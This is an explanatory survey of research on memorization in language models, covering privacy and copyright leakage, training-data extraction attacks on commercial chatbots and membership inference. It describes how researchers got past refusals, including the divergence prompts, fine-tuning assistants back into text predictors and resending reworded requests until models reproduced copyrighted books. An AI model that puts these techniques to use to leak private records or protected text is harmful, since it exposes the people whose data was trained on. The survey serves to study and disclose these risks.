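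A test that requires an exact match of 50 tokens misses any copy with even one word changed. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted continuations that differed from the original by a few tokens. This raised the share of Wikipedia passages counted as recoverable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. The chance of recovering one passage of *The Great Gatsby* from an older Llama model in a single try rose from 14% to at least 36%.

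For privacy, the more serious gap is short items. A phone number takes up only a few tokens, so the test registers it only if the model also reproduces the words around it. Researchers require long matches to rule out coincidence, but a short match can also rule it out if the text is unpredictable. Ten random digits will almost never match by chance, although five ordinary words easily can. Short items are also easier for a model to reproduce. If it gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it will reproduce a 50-token passage about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50) and a five-token number about 59% of the time (0.9^5). A low score on the 50-token test is therefore weak evidence that a model won't reproduce phone numbers.

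### Measurements in open models

Carlini and colleagues measured how size and duplication affect memorization in the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion weights. Every tenfold increase in size raised the share of test passages the models completed from their openings by 19 percentage points. To check that larger models weren't just better at guessing, they gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had different training data. It completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The share GPT-Neo completed also rose steadily with the number of copies in the training data and with the length of the opening. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

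These percentages are high because the researchers chose many duplicated passages. From a random sample, they estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of its training data. Larger models do not always memorize more. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller fraction of the same dataset than the smallest GPT-Neo model did, perhaps because OPT's developers had removed duplicates and used a somewhat different mix of text.

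Averages also hide how much of an individual work a model has memorized. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection. The researchers moved through each book in small steps, calculating how likely each model was to produce the next 50 tokens when given the previous 50. The table shows the share of each of two books that lies within passages a model would produce at least 1% or at least 50% of the time. All three models in the table had Books3 in their training data.

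| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% | Same book, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | Same book, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of Books3 passages on average, but nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated almost the entire book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues later recovered much of the same book from some deployed chatbots (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

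Other companies' models of similar size had memorized far less. About 49% of *The Alchemist* was recoverable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% from a DeepSeek model and 6% from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. But a low score can understate how much a model has memorized. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the share recoverable from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers supplied openings of 800 tokens instead of 50.

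The 2026 measurements still rely on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, which are well behind the best current models. The tests require a model's token probabilities and reliable knowledge of what was in its training data. Outsiders rarely have both for the leading commercial models, so comparable figures would have to come from the developers.

### How much a model can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small models can memorize by training them on random sequences of tokens. These sequences contain no general patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As the dataset grew, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

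The figure depends on the set-up. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per parameter for facts that a model had seen 1,000 times, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in a random-data test modeled on that of Morris and colleagues. Even at the highest estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold only about 29 billion bits. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, like one model that Morris and colleagues cite, that is about 0.002 bits per token. This assumes that the estimate holds for models hundreds of times larger than the ones Morris and colleagues measured.

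A model therefore cannot store most of its training text, but this limit on total storage does not protect any particular item. Ten random digits carry about 33 bits, which roughly nine parameters can store.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary web text from which they had removed every duplicate. With very small training sets, they could recover every passage from its opening. As the sets grew, the recovery rate fell almost to the rate for passages the models had never seen. They conclude that producing a text does not prove that a model memorized it. Cooper and colleagues reply that some supposedly unseen passages in such experiments have near-duplicates in the training data, and that a properly matched comparison can still separate memorization from good guessing. The two positions are fairly close, since both rely on comparison with unseen text. Morris and colleagues'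 experiment also removed repetition, which is the main reason that *Harry Potter* is recoverable.

### The claim that models store only statistical patterns

AI companies defending copyright lawsuits have argued that their models contain only "statistical correlations" and no copies of particular works. This is a fair description for most training text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. A model also contains no text file that someone could open and read.

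For some passages, however, the model predicts each next word with near certainty, for page after page. The model has then stored the text as well as learned a statistical pattern, much as a compressed file stores a document without containing any readable sentences. Chance cannot explain these results. The study that tested the 200 books also ran the same procedure on a novel published after Llama 3.1's training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage in the novel had a probability above 1 in 10^15, far below the study's threshold of 1 in 1,000 for counting a passage as extracted.

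They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. From one copyrighted book, it could reproduce only a few famous quotations, including lines from the Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. It had presumably learned them from other sources. A model could learn personal data in the same way, so leaving one document out of the training data does not help if other documents repeat its contents.

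### One person's record and a famous book

A training set may contain a popular novel many times, in full copies, excerpts and quotations, but a letter about one patient only once. In the fairly small models that Carlini and colleagues studied, text that appeared only once was rarely memorized. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to store every fact in the public database Wikidata. Someone whose details appeared once among trillions of tokens is therefore fairly safe from extraction, and would be just as safe without refusal training.

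This safety is statistical and weaker than it looks. If a model memorized only one in a million of the records it saw once, a collection of a billion such records would still leave 1,000 people exposed, with no easy way for them to find out. Many records also appear more often than their owners realize. An email signature repeats a phone number at the foot of every message, and directory websites copy one another. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers became easier to extract the more often they occurred in the training data. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains that models can also piece a text together from partly overlapping versions, which is one reason why removing exact duplicates reduces memorization without ending it.

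The format of a record also affects how strongly a model memorizes it. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, tables, lists and other text unlike ordinary prose were among the most strongly memorized documents, and many personal records have a similar format.

Fine-tuning removes much of the protection that comes from a large training set. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand customer files may train on each one several times, and the dataset is tiny compared with the model's capacity. These conditions are closer to the smallest training sets of Morris and colleagues, from which they recovered everything, than to pre-training on the web. The same conditions also make it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the data.

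## Extracting training data from models trained to refuse

Chatbots are harder to test for memorization than base models, because they reply to text instead of continuing it and may refuse requests for memorized passages. Several teams have therefore attacked commercial models directly. They recovered training data from the models of every company they tested, though the amounts varied widely.

### The first attack on ChatGPT

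In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe attacks on ChatGPT in 2023 and early 2024. They first prompted GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, with snippets of Wikipedia, as they had done with open models, and collected 50 million tokens of replies.

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers instead compared the model's output with nine terabytes of web text merged from four public training sets. They counted output as memorized wherever 50 tokens in a row matched that text exactly. By this measure, only 0.02% of GPT-3.5's output was memorized. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the model had stored very little of its training data.

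The researchers then ran the same probe on GPT-3.5 Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. At least 0.85% of its output was memorized, about 40 times the chat model's rate. They presumed that the two models were similar in size, so the chat model had probably memorized a great deal too, though the probe revealed little of it. Refusal training can explain only part of the gap. Post-training also teaches a model to answer text rather than continue it, and the chat software puts everything a user types into a conversational format.

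The first attack required only paid access to the model through OpenAI's programming interface. The researchers gave the model a repetitive task with no natural end. It did the task correctly for a while, then began producing unrelated text. The researchers call this divergence. Much of the text was nonsense, but some was training data. The model had stopped behaving like a chatbot and gone back to predicting text as a base model does.

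It is still unclear why this happens. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) offers a clue from Llama 2 70B, an open model whose token probabilities the researchers could read. The model seemed to produce memorized text only after a sustained period of high uncertainty about the next token, though high uncertainty did not always lead to memorized text. When the model produced nonsense or kept repeating, any rise in uncertainty was usually smaller or shorter.

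Nasr and colleagues spent $200 on queries and extracted 27,171 different memorized strings from GPT-3.5, at less than a cent each. (The paper's introduction gives the number as "more than 10,000" for the same sum.) They probably extracted more than that, because their check could recognize only text that was in the nine-terabyte collection. The model output over 93% of the strings just once, which suggests that a larger budget would have extracted many more. The longest string was over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service.

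The versions of the task differed only slightly, but the most productive one yielded over 164 times as much training text as some others. Someone who had tested the model with only a few unproductive versions would have found almost nothing and might have declared it safe.

Automatic tools found phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs, or 9.5%. These outputs did not necessarily expose private individuals, because the tools make mistakes, a model can invent a number, and many phone numbers on the web belong to businesses. The researchers state more firmly that they recovered personal information about "dozens of individuals". They also recovered an exact bitcoin address and web addresses containing long random codes, which a model could hardly have guessed.

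An attacker without the nine-terabyte collection would need another way to separate real training data from invented text. The researchers tried a standard statistical score that estimates how likely an output is to be memorized, and checked the results by manually searching the web. Of the highest-scoring outputs, a little over 30% proved to be real. The automatic check recognized only about 15%, so it missed about half of what the manual search found. Even with the score, most of the outputs an attacker selected would have been invented or impossible to confirm.

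The attack was also narrow, and it did not work on GPT-4. The researchers spent $113 on 3,750 attempts against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model diverged in 44% of them, but the researchers could trace its output to only 23 training documents. All twelve open models they tried also diverged, but the three with reported figures almost never produced memorized text when they diverged. The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack no longer works on ChatGPT, but they warn that the general problem of divergence remains.

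### Fine-tuning a chatbot back into a text predictor

The second attack used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which trains a model on example conversations that customers upload. Nasr and colleagues uploaded 1,000 examples in which the user gives the first few words of a document and the assistant replies with the whole document. This taught the model to continue text again, undoing much of its post-training. The fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4.

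The researchers then gave each model 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia. The table shows the share of replies that contained at least one memorized string of 50 tokens. For the last column, they fine-tuned the models on text they had already extracted with the first attack.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | After fine-tuning on extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
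| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

Almost none of the memorized text came from the fine-tuning examples, so the models must have stored it before fine-tuning. Fixing the first attack does not stop the second, because an attacker who can no longer collect extracted text can still fine-tune on ordinary public documents. These raise GPT-3.5's extraction rate about 35-fold (middle column), and they contain nothing that a filter would reject. Nasr and colleagues think that OpenAI could not easily prevent this attack without major changes to its fine-tuning service.

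Fine-tuning also lets an attacker target specific text. When the researchers gave fine-tuned GPT-3.5 the beginnings of passages they knew it had memorized, it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly more than 75% of the time. For excerpts from published books, which may not have been in the training data, the rate was about 4% for GPT-3.5 and about 6% for GPT-4.

In one test, a filter outside the model stopped the attack by cutting GPT-3.5 off a few tokens after it began to reproduce *New York Times* articles named in the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI. The fine-tuned GPT-4 had no such filter and reproduced parts of many of the articles. This kind of filter protects text that the company has listed in advance, which is feasible for the articles in a lawsuit but much harder for every private detail on the web.

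The second attack recovered the most text per reply but far less personal data than the first. Among 1,000 replies, only three from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4 contained a phone number or email address, and none did when the researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary documents. A general extraction rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model will reveal personal data.

### Weaker results on open assistants

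The attack extracted much less memorized text from Llama 2 than from OpenAI's models. Because Meta published both the base model and the assistant, the researchers could measure how much of the base model's behavior the attack restored. The 70-billion-parameter base model produced memorized text in 9.64% of replies, the assistant in none, and the fine-tuned assistant in at most 3.71%. Either post-training had removed some of the memorized text, or the attack was too weak to extract it.

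Nasr and colleagues think that stronger attacks may exist, and Ko and colleagues have since built one that requires access to a model's weights but not to its training data. They first fine-tuned the assistant model on questions paired with wrong answers, to weaken its post-training. Then they used the weights to search for input text that made it as uncertain as possible, because they had seen models become uncertain before producing memorized text.

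The new attack reached extraction rates of up to 18.8% on Llama 3 Instruct 70B and 10.6% on Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B, compared with 2.8% and 1.0% for the earlier fine-tuning attack under similar conditions. These models are newer than Llama 2, so the results do not establish what happened to Llama 2's missing text. But they show that a low extraction rate may reflect the attack used rather than how much text the model has stored.

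### Whole books from four commercial models

The attacks on ChatGPT recovered short strings. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a commercial model would reproduce an entire book. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through the companies' programming interfaces. They gave the model only a sentence or two from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the original, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book's text.

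The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order, a much stricter test than a 50-token match. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost shown is for the requests to continue.

| Model | Tries to get past the first refusal | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
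| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first. The researchers got past the refusals with a program that repeatedly sent the request, with small random changes to its wording, until one version worked. Many attempts can succeed even when each one is unlikely to, and these cost little. Refusal training still made a difference. GPT-4.1 often needed between 10 and 1,000 times as many tries as Claude, and it always refused to continue at some point after starting a book. With *Harry Potter*, it stopped at the end of the first chapter.

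But the 4.0% measures where GPT-4.1 stopped, and the model may have memorized much more of the book. It sometimes agreed to a request it had refused earlier. When the researchers restarted from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. This version of the attack requires more of the original book, so it suits an attacker who already has a copy.

Gemini and Grok continued the book without the researchers trying to overcome a refusal. As a second safeguard, Google's software sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. The researchers mostly avoided this by changing how they requested the text.

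The table is not a ranking of the companies, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the procedure separately for each model and usually report a single run. Another set-up might have changed the order. The *Harry Potter* results are also far from typical. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books and two older ones, and most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude reproduced at least 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

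They had picked most of the thirteen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, so even the low figures come from books that were good candidates for extraction. Extraction failed at the first step with all four models for one of them, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, and for a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. The second failure was expected, and it supports the view that the successes came from memorization rather than good guessing.

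The researchers notified the four companies in September 2025. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. In December, when the researchers' 90-day waiting period ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The companies have since released newer models, and these results do not show how well those models resist the procedure.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

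In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) claim that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, though this is disputed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, a task a company might want a writing assistant to do. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The longest unbroken passage they recovered was more than 460 words long.

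Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered 7.4% of a book on average by the same measure, and never matched more than 26 words in a row. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's books reproduced text by more than 30 other authors. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, while machine-written stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books restores access to text that a model stored in pre-training. If they are right, a customer could accidentally undo a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for an innocent purpose.

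Cooper, a co-author of both the ChatGPT attacks and the book experiments on the four commercial models, agrees that fine-tuning can expose memorized text, but objected in September 2026 to a measure that counts matches as short as five words. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported coverage of 20–51% even though no match between a reply and the passage it was meant to reproduce was longer than 20 words.

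The prompts may also have given away part of the answer. Each summary was about half as long as the original passage and described its events in the same order. If a summary names two characters and says they went down to a marsh one night, a capable model may write the book's own sentence without having memorized it. Liu and colleagues discounted strings of five or more words that appeared in the summary, but a model could still rebuild a sentence from words scattered through the summary.

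Without a test on books the models had never seen, nobody can tell how many matches arise in these ways. The paper's closest equivalent is its experiment with machine-written stories, after which GPT-4o's output covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper points out that the paper called this result "near-zero extraction" but treated similar scores elsewhere as evidence of memorization.

The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does not mention Cooper's note, but it adds evidence on some of these points, including a breakdown of matches by length. For models trained on Murakami and tested on other authors' books, coverage averaged 48.5%. Matches of five to nine words made up 76.6% of that coverage, and passages of 50 words or more made up 5.6%. Multiplying 48.5% by 5.6% suggests that these long passages covered only about 3% of a typical book. The figure was much higher for some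 books. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of 50 words or more.

Liu and colleagues also added an estimate of how much coverage arises by chance. They compared each book with text that the models had written from summaries of an unrelated book. Average coverage was 11.1%, well below the main results. Because those summaries described another book, they could not have leaked the wording of the one being scored, so the comparison does not measure leakage.

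The paper also reports almost no relationship between how closely the summaries followed the original wording and how long the matches were. This is good evidence that leakage does not explain the longest matches, which Cooper had already accepted as genuine, but it is little evidence about the five-word matches that make up most of the total. The test that Cooper asked for, on books too new to be in the training data, is still missing.

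The 85–90% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much of a book these models memorized. But the long passages are reliable evidence that fine-tuning can make an assistant output text it would otherwise withhold, which matters more for data protection. The paper's results for Llama 3.1 405B also support this. The base model covered as much as 92% of a book, with passages of up to 2,680 words. The assistant version covered 10.5–24.5%, and fine-tuning raised this to 49.7–80.3%. These percentages come from the disputed measure, but chance and leakage could not produce a 2,680-word passage.

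Cooper adds that the paper left out the cost of the attack, which is part of any threat model. Cooper estimates about $11,500 for GPT-4o's output alone, or roughly $140 a book. The attacker also needs a copy of the book to write the summaries and to tell which passages in the output are real. This makes the attack an impractical way to pirate a novel. Someone seeking a private record would likewise have to know most of its contents beforehand.

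### Recovering post-training data

Assistants can also reveal their post-training data. Special markers separate the turns of a conversation, such as the one that opens the user's turn, and a model usually first encounters them in post-training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, exploited this by giving an open model only the opening markers. The model generated a user's question and often an answer, and many of these closely resembled its post-training examples.

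Barbero and colleagues ran their main test on OLMo 2 13B because its developer has published the 939,000 examples from the first stage of its post-training. They generated samples from the model and searched the published examples for the closest match to each. When they compared the texts character by character, the model seemed to have reproduced almost nothing. They then compared meanings, using a second model that represents each text as a list of numbers. By their conservative estimate, the character comparison had missed at least nine-tenths of the material they could extract.

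One extracted sample was a multiple-choice arithmetic problem that matched a training example in its question, correct answer and most of its worked solution, but four of the five answer options had different numbers. Such differences hardly matter to a competitor who wants to copy a developer's training data. In the study, a base model trained on the extracted samples regained a meaningful part of the original assistant's performance. But a medical record with the wrong numbers would no longer describe the patient accurately. The study shows that the substance of post-training data can leak, which is weaker evidence of a risk to personal details than to trade secrets.

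The attack requires control over the markers. People who run an open model have that control, but commercial chat services normally add the markers themselves, so Barbero and colleagues say the attack does not immediately apply to closed models.

### From books to personal records

The most striking of these results involve famous, heavily duplicated books. Liu and colleagues found that the more ratings a book had on the website Goodreads, the more of it their models reproduced, with a rank correlation of 0.70. A letter about one patient is far more obscure than *The Duchess War*, which none of the four commercial models continued correctly. The 95.8% recovered from *Harry Potter* is therefore almost useless for estimating the chance that a chatbot will reveal a particular person's record.

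This objection is right about how much models memorize, but it does not make refusal training a reliable safeguard. Refusal matters only for records that the model did memorize, and in the experiments, refusals and other chat behavior often failed to stop models from reproducing memorized books. The attacks on ChatGPT extracted memorized text without requesting books, and the output included computer code, research abstracts and people's contact details as well as passages from novels.

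Developers may train models to refuse requests for personal data more strictly than requests for copyrighted text. Gemini and Grok continued *Harry Potter* on request but might have refused to give a home address. Stricter refusals would make it harder to get the address by asking directly. They would do less against fine-tuning or divergence, because those attacks don't use requests that are recognizably about a person.

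The two cases differ more in what an attacker has to know. Ahmed and colleagues started with the first words of each book and had a complete copy to check the results against. Someone looking for a stranger's medical letter has neither, although many official letters begin with standard wording. The divergence attack needed no such knowledge, but it gave the attacker no control over whose details came out, so it would have been nearly useless to a stalker looking for one person. But a company that has promised to protect everyone in its data would have to count the exposure of each of those dozens of people as a failure.

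A phone number is much easier to reproduce than a chapter, so a model that failed on every book could still leak short items. The experiments could not have detected most leaks of private records, because Nasr and colleagues counted text as memorized only if they could find it in their collection of public web pages. If ChatGPT had produced a page from a confidential file that OpenAI had licensed, they would have classed it as invented. Every personal detail they confirmed as memorized was therefore already public somewhere, although the person concerned may not have known or may have wanted it removed. Researchers would need the developer's own training data to search for leaks of records that were never public.

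The book results may carry over best to fine-tuned models, because a company's customer files, like popular books, may be repeated in training. There is also some evidence that fine-tuning a model on personal data can lead it to output other personal data. Liu and colleagues cite work by Borkar and colleagues (2025) and Goel and colleagues (2026) that found an effect like theirs when the fine-tuning text contained personal information. Nasr and colleagues advise against training and deploying language models for any privacy-sensitive use "without extreme safeguards", and the models they attacked had already undergone post-training meant to stop such leaks.

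## Inferring whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference can reveal that a developer trained on a record, even if the model never reproduces it. The attacker already has the record and learns nothing else about it, but its presence in the training data can itself be private. Suppose an addiction clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' notes, and an insurer has one customer's medical summary, which does not mention the clinic. If the insurer can tell that the summary was among the notes, it learns that the customer went to the clinic for treatment.

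In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested whether they could infer if a record was in the training data of classification models, including models built with commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. Their test data included hospital discharge records. Writers and patients can use the same technique to find out whether a company trained on their text without permission.

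### An attack without a request

Training a model on a text usually raises the probability the model assigns to that text. An attacker can measure this by running the text through the model and recording the probability it assigns to each token, given the ones before it. This involves no request for the model to refuse and no generated reply, so refusal training can't prevent it.

The attacker needs the probabilities, which anyone with the model's weights can compute. Some companies' programming interfaces also return them for at least part of the text.

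### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The simplest score for a text is its average log-probability per token. But a high score may only mean that the text is predictable. A standard consent form will score well in any model, including models that never saw that copy. Stronger attacks therefore compare the target model with a reference model, which should be as similar as possible but trained without the text:

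score = average log-probability in the target model − average log-probability in the reference model

The attacker then sets a threshold and flags every text that scores above it as a member of the training data. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes an attack's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. An attack can have a fairly high AUC and still be useless for identifying individual members, because that requires a threshold with few false positives. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would correctly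 flag 1% of members.

### Attacks with many reference models

Low-compute attacks without reference models have often done little better than guessing on language models. This might have been because the attacks were poor or because there was little to find. To investigate, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. In their main experiments, they attacked each target using 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the same pool of web text. About half of the reference models had been trained on any given text, so the attacker could see what scores to expect when a text was in the training data and when it wasn't.

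The attack clearly beat guessing. But when the researchers trained the target in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to its size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's AUC was 0.553. Using 256 reference models instead of 128 improved the result by only 0.2%. Repeating the training data made a bigger difference, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

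Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the texts most exposed to membership inference could be extracted. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack flagged most confidently in one model, 713 were in the training data. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. A company that tests its model only for extraction could therefore miss leaks about which texts were in the training data.

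### The OLMo 2 experiment

An ideal reference model would be identical to the target except for the text in question. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, using OLMo 2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute trained it on 4 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final stage before post-training. It released enough detail for outsiders to repeat that final stage exactly.

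The researchers re-ran the final stage with a small part of the text replaced. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how well the model could already predict them. For each pair, they chose at random which document to insert and which to hold out. The institute's original run served as the reference because the rest of its data was the same and in the same order.

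The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted once. The documents were research papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Inserting a document raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average (0.0221 in natural-log units). In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner.

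Training on a document once therefore left a clear trace on average, but individual scores varied so much that the trace rarely identified a particular document. The AUC was 0.767, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the attack detected only 3.8% of the documents in the training data. The table shows how these results changed with the reference model. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting that a whole collection was in the training data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

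| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Same recipe and data, in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Published model from before the final stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None | 0.519 | 1.4% | Not reported |

No real attacker would have the reference model in the top row. An attacker with enough computing power and the developer's training recipe might approximate the one in the second row, but few developers publish their data.

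A collection is easier to detect than a single document because individual variation averages out. So someone might establish that a developer trained on a hospital's files without being able to say whether any one patient's file was included. But the comparison documents must be of the same kind as the documents being tested. Inserting so many research papers also raised the probability the model assigned to other research papers, and this increase was larger than the additional increase for the inserted papers. When the researchers used Stack Exchange posts as the comparison for 13 papers that neither run had trained on, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

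Some documents were much more exposed than average. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the attack caught 52.0% of the Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of the full research papers. Banaei and colleagues describe the posts as short and often formulaic. Many clinical notes are too, so the risk to them may be higher than the overall rate of 3.8%. Adjusting each score for its likely noise raised the overall rate to 8.8%, and also using separate thresholds raised it to 31.4%.

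Repetition also made research papers easier to detect. The attack caught 6% of those inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These rates are imprecise because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition, and one or two held-out papers determined the threshold.

### How often a flagged record is a true member

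The chance that a flagged record really was in the training data also depends on how many of the candidates were. If a share s of candidates are members,

chance that a flagged record is a member = (true-positive rate × s) / [true-positive rate × s + false-positive rate × (1 − s)]

Suppose an attacker has 100,000 candidate records, of which 1% are members of the training set. An attack with a true-positive rate of 3.8% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 38 of the 1,000 members and 990 of the 99,000 non-members. Only 38 of the 1,028 flagged records, or about 3.7%, are members. If half the candidates were members, the same attack would flag 1,900 members and 500 non-members, and about 79% of the flagged records would be members.

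An attacker who screens a whole city's population for a clinic's patients will therefore mostly flag the wrong people. An attacker who already has good reason to suspect someone can learn much more from the same test. Repetition in the training data also helps the attacker. If the clinic's notes were as detectable as the papers inserted eight times, a flag would be right about 44% of the time even when only 1% of candidates were members.

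### The trace after post-training

Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the institute's full post-training recipe, using identical data and settings. At the point corresponding to the released assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, but the share of members detected at a 1% false positive rate rose slightly, to 4.7%. Post-training also changed which documents were easy to detect, so a record that was hard to detect before it was not necessarily hard afterward.

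The recipe began with 861,812 example conversations, then DPO on 371,767 pairs of answers. Two rounds of reinforcement learning followed, the first on 29,689 mathematics and instruction-following prompts and the second on 7,499 mathematics prompts, with software checking the answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the institute's report on the model, says the recipe was adapted from an earlier one called Tülu 3. The example conversations in Tülu 3, described in *Tulu 3* (2024), include safety data, some of which teach the model to decline requests.

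The experiment included refusal training, but the researchers did not train a version without the safety examples, so nobody can tell how much those examples contributed to the small decline. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answering correctly and following instructions, not for refusing. The inserted documents were also ordinary public text, not private records that the model had learned to withhold.

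Even so, a developer has little reason to expect refusal training to remove evidence of membership, because the attack involves no request for the model to refuse. In this small model, most of the average effect remained after a realistic training recipe that included refusals.

### The dispute over whether the attacks work

Much of the earlier evidence for membership inference came from flawed tests. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onward as non-members. The two sets differ in topic and style, so an attack can separate them without detecting whether a model was trained on them. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple classifiers with no access to the model could beat the published attacks on such tests. On WikiMIA, a classifier that only counted words identified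 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%.

In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer test by stopping a model partway through training and comparing text it had already seen (members) with text it had not yet reached (non-members). Since the developer had shuffled all the text before training, the two groups should not differ in any other way. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

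*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found somewhat better results. It tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using members and non-members with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar quality and dates. The best average AUC was 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text, and larger models were easier to attack only up to 13 billion parameters. Banaei and colleagues point out that the test did not match documents by how predictable they were, so some of the apparent success may reflect predictability rather than membership.

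In fair tests, attacks without a reference model mostly recover little about text that a model saw once in pre-training. Experiments with good reference models show that such text still leaves a trace, but an attacker can rarely use it to identify one document.

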